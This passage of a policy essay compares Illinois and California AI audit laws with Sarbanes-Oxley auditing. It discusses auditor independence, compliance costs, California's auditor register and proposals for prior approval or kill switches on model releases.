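Illinois also accepts a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard requires equivalent independent audits. This makes it harder for companies to avoid the state's audit duty by following a weaker federal rule, though Congress could still override the state's law directly.

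### Does an auditor share in management?

Financial auditors have faced this question for decades. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Its Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess the controls that keep their accounts accurate. At most larger companies, an outside auditor must check those controls too.

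An auditor might report that one employee can both approve and pay an invoice. That is a criticism of how managers run the company, and they will usually fix the problem before the next audit. But the auditor can't decide what the company buys or whom it employs. Federal independence rules forbid auditors to act as managers of the companies they audit or to design the financial systems they later check, because they would then be judging their own work.

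The Illinois auditor has a similar role. It can report that Larkspur broke its own rules and that its safety staff are too weak, but Larkspur can still release its next model the same day. The auditor therefore checks Larkspur's management without taking part in it. That would change if Larkspur needed a favourable report before releasing a model.

A critic can fairly answer that companies change their behaviour to please auditors. Financial auditors do influence what managers write down, who signs it and how many people look at it. Their influence is strongest over procedures and much weaker over products, and the Illinois audit is also likely to affect procedures most.

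An AI audit is less predictable than a financial audit for three reasons. Financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules, while the Illinois act refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which nobody has settled for AI safety. A federal board inspects financial auditors and can punish them, but the Illinois act creates no equivalent for AI auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, while the Illinois act leaves the choice to the company, so the executives under review could make it.

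That last difference could make the audits too lenient. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit. Illinois forbids a "financial interest" between the auditor and the company but doesn't say whether a separate consulting contract counts as one.

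#### What Sarbanes-Oxley has cost

A 2009 study by Securities and Exchange Commission staff found that companies subject to the outside check spent an average of $2.87 million a year complying with Section 404 before regulators simplified the rules in 2007, and $2.33 million afterwards. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, at companies that had lost their exemption from the outside check.

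If an Illinois audit and the preparation for it cost Larkspur $2.33 million, that would be about 0.12 percent of its $2 billion revenue. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, it would be nearly 0.5 percent. The actual cost could be quite different, because few people are qualified to do these audits and the first ones will have no settled method.

Section 404 has burdened small companies the most. Iliev (2010) compared companies on either side of a size limit for complying with it. He found that the section made companies report their earnings more cautiously but, on balance, reduced the market value of small ones. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) studied small companies that were always exempt from the outside check. They estimated that these companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in operating performance because some did not correct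 weaknesses. Both studies can be right because they examine different groups of companies. Neither provides much evidence about the giant companies that will pay for most AI audits.

Financial regulation also offers a longer test of the claim that disclosure is a first step toward heavier control. Federal law has required disclosure by listed companies since the 1930s. The duties have grown, with a large addition after the Enron scandal, but Congress has also cut some back. In 2010 it permanently exempted small listed companies from the outside check of their financial controls, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed ones for up to five years. Securities regulators still have no power to decide which products a listed company may sell.

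### California regulates the auditors

California lawmakers have repeatedly considered mandatory AI audits. They removed the requirement from SB 53, a 2025 law on companion chatbots and a health-care bill, and Newsom vetoed another chatbot bill that had once contained it. According to the Assembly committee, no bill requiring independent AI audits had become law in the state by July 2026.

SB 813 began as a much broader bill. An early version, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the Attorney General approve private bodies that certified AI models as safe. If a certified model later hurt someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The certifying bodies could have withdrawn certification, and with it this valuable legal protection.

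By the committee hearing on 1 July, the bill instead called for a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough to write them for every industry, an argument close to Hayek's. TechNet opposed the bill because other states were developing different schemes. No leading AI developer appeared on the committee's list of supporters or opponents.

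The enacted law drops the commission. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must decide by 2028 how outside bodies can qualify as "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The law doesn't require anyone to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit to develop or release a model. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under the law's standards is relevant but doesn't settle the case.

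The bill got weaker in the summer of the Hugging Face attack, when critics would have expected it to get stronger. The attack may still have helped it pass. In his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said that Californians had learned "just this week" of real threats from AI agents, but the same statement calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework".

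AB 1405 has more force, though it applies to auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, and they must be independent of the companies they check. The agency can set fees, write regulations, investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register.

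The best evidence for the claim that agencies grow comes from the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). It reported a cost estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill, at least two and a half times what the state's Department of Justice expected to spend annually on SB 53. But that money doesn't give the agency any power over Larkspur's models.

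The two laws could still make mandatory audits more likely. In opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no proper standards or oversight. California is now building some of what they said was missing. Once it has a register of qualified auditors, a later legislature could add a yearly audit requirement to SB 53 with a short amendment, and the trade groups would have lost one of their better arguments against it. Auditors would also have a commercial reason to support the change.

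### From audits to permission

Letting someone outside the company stop a release would be a larger change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes. Less than a year after his company had supported SB 53, he wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency". He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his plan, modelled on aviation safety, the government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

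This is prior approval, and critics can cite it as proof that supporters of disclosure wanted more all along. Anthropic had said so openly in 2024, when it predicted that some third-party testing would eventually become a legal requirement but argued that governments and companies should first experiment to find out what worked. Amodei's stated reason for moving faster was that once-abstract risks were now "clearly here". He was responding to what the models could do and would have had the same reason without SB 53.

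CSIS also expects the case for legal limits on releases to grow stronger. It cites Anthropic, which decided in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public because the model could find security flaws. CSIS says that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and another company might have chosen differently. The White House then considered a government review before release, although Congress had passed no frontier disclosure law that could have led to this.

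In June, CSIS reported that a mandatory shutdown power had lost support among the states. By November, according to CalMatters, Newsom was promoting a "kill switch" to halt dangerous releases, two years after he vetoed SB 1047. If California enacted such a power, critics would have their clearest example yet of a state moving from disclosure to direct control. But the Hugging Face attack would be a more likely cause than the reports filed under SB 53, because the companies made the attack public themselves.

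Someone can support disclosure without supporting the steps that might follow. John Bailey takes this kind of position in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), a study of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and he values that these laws hold developers to their safety commitments.

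By his reasoning, a law goes too far when it prescribes how a company must make its models safe. A legislature could still require Larkspur to publish its framework, follow it and perhaps let an auditor check that it had, because Larkspur could update the framework as its models changed. A fixed safety test written into law would go too far, since the test could be out of date before the next model was ready.
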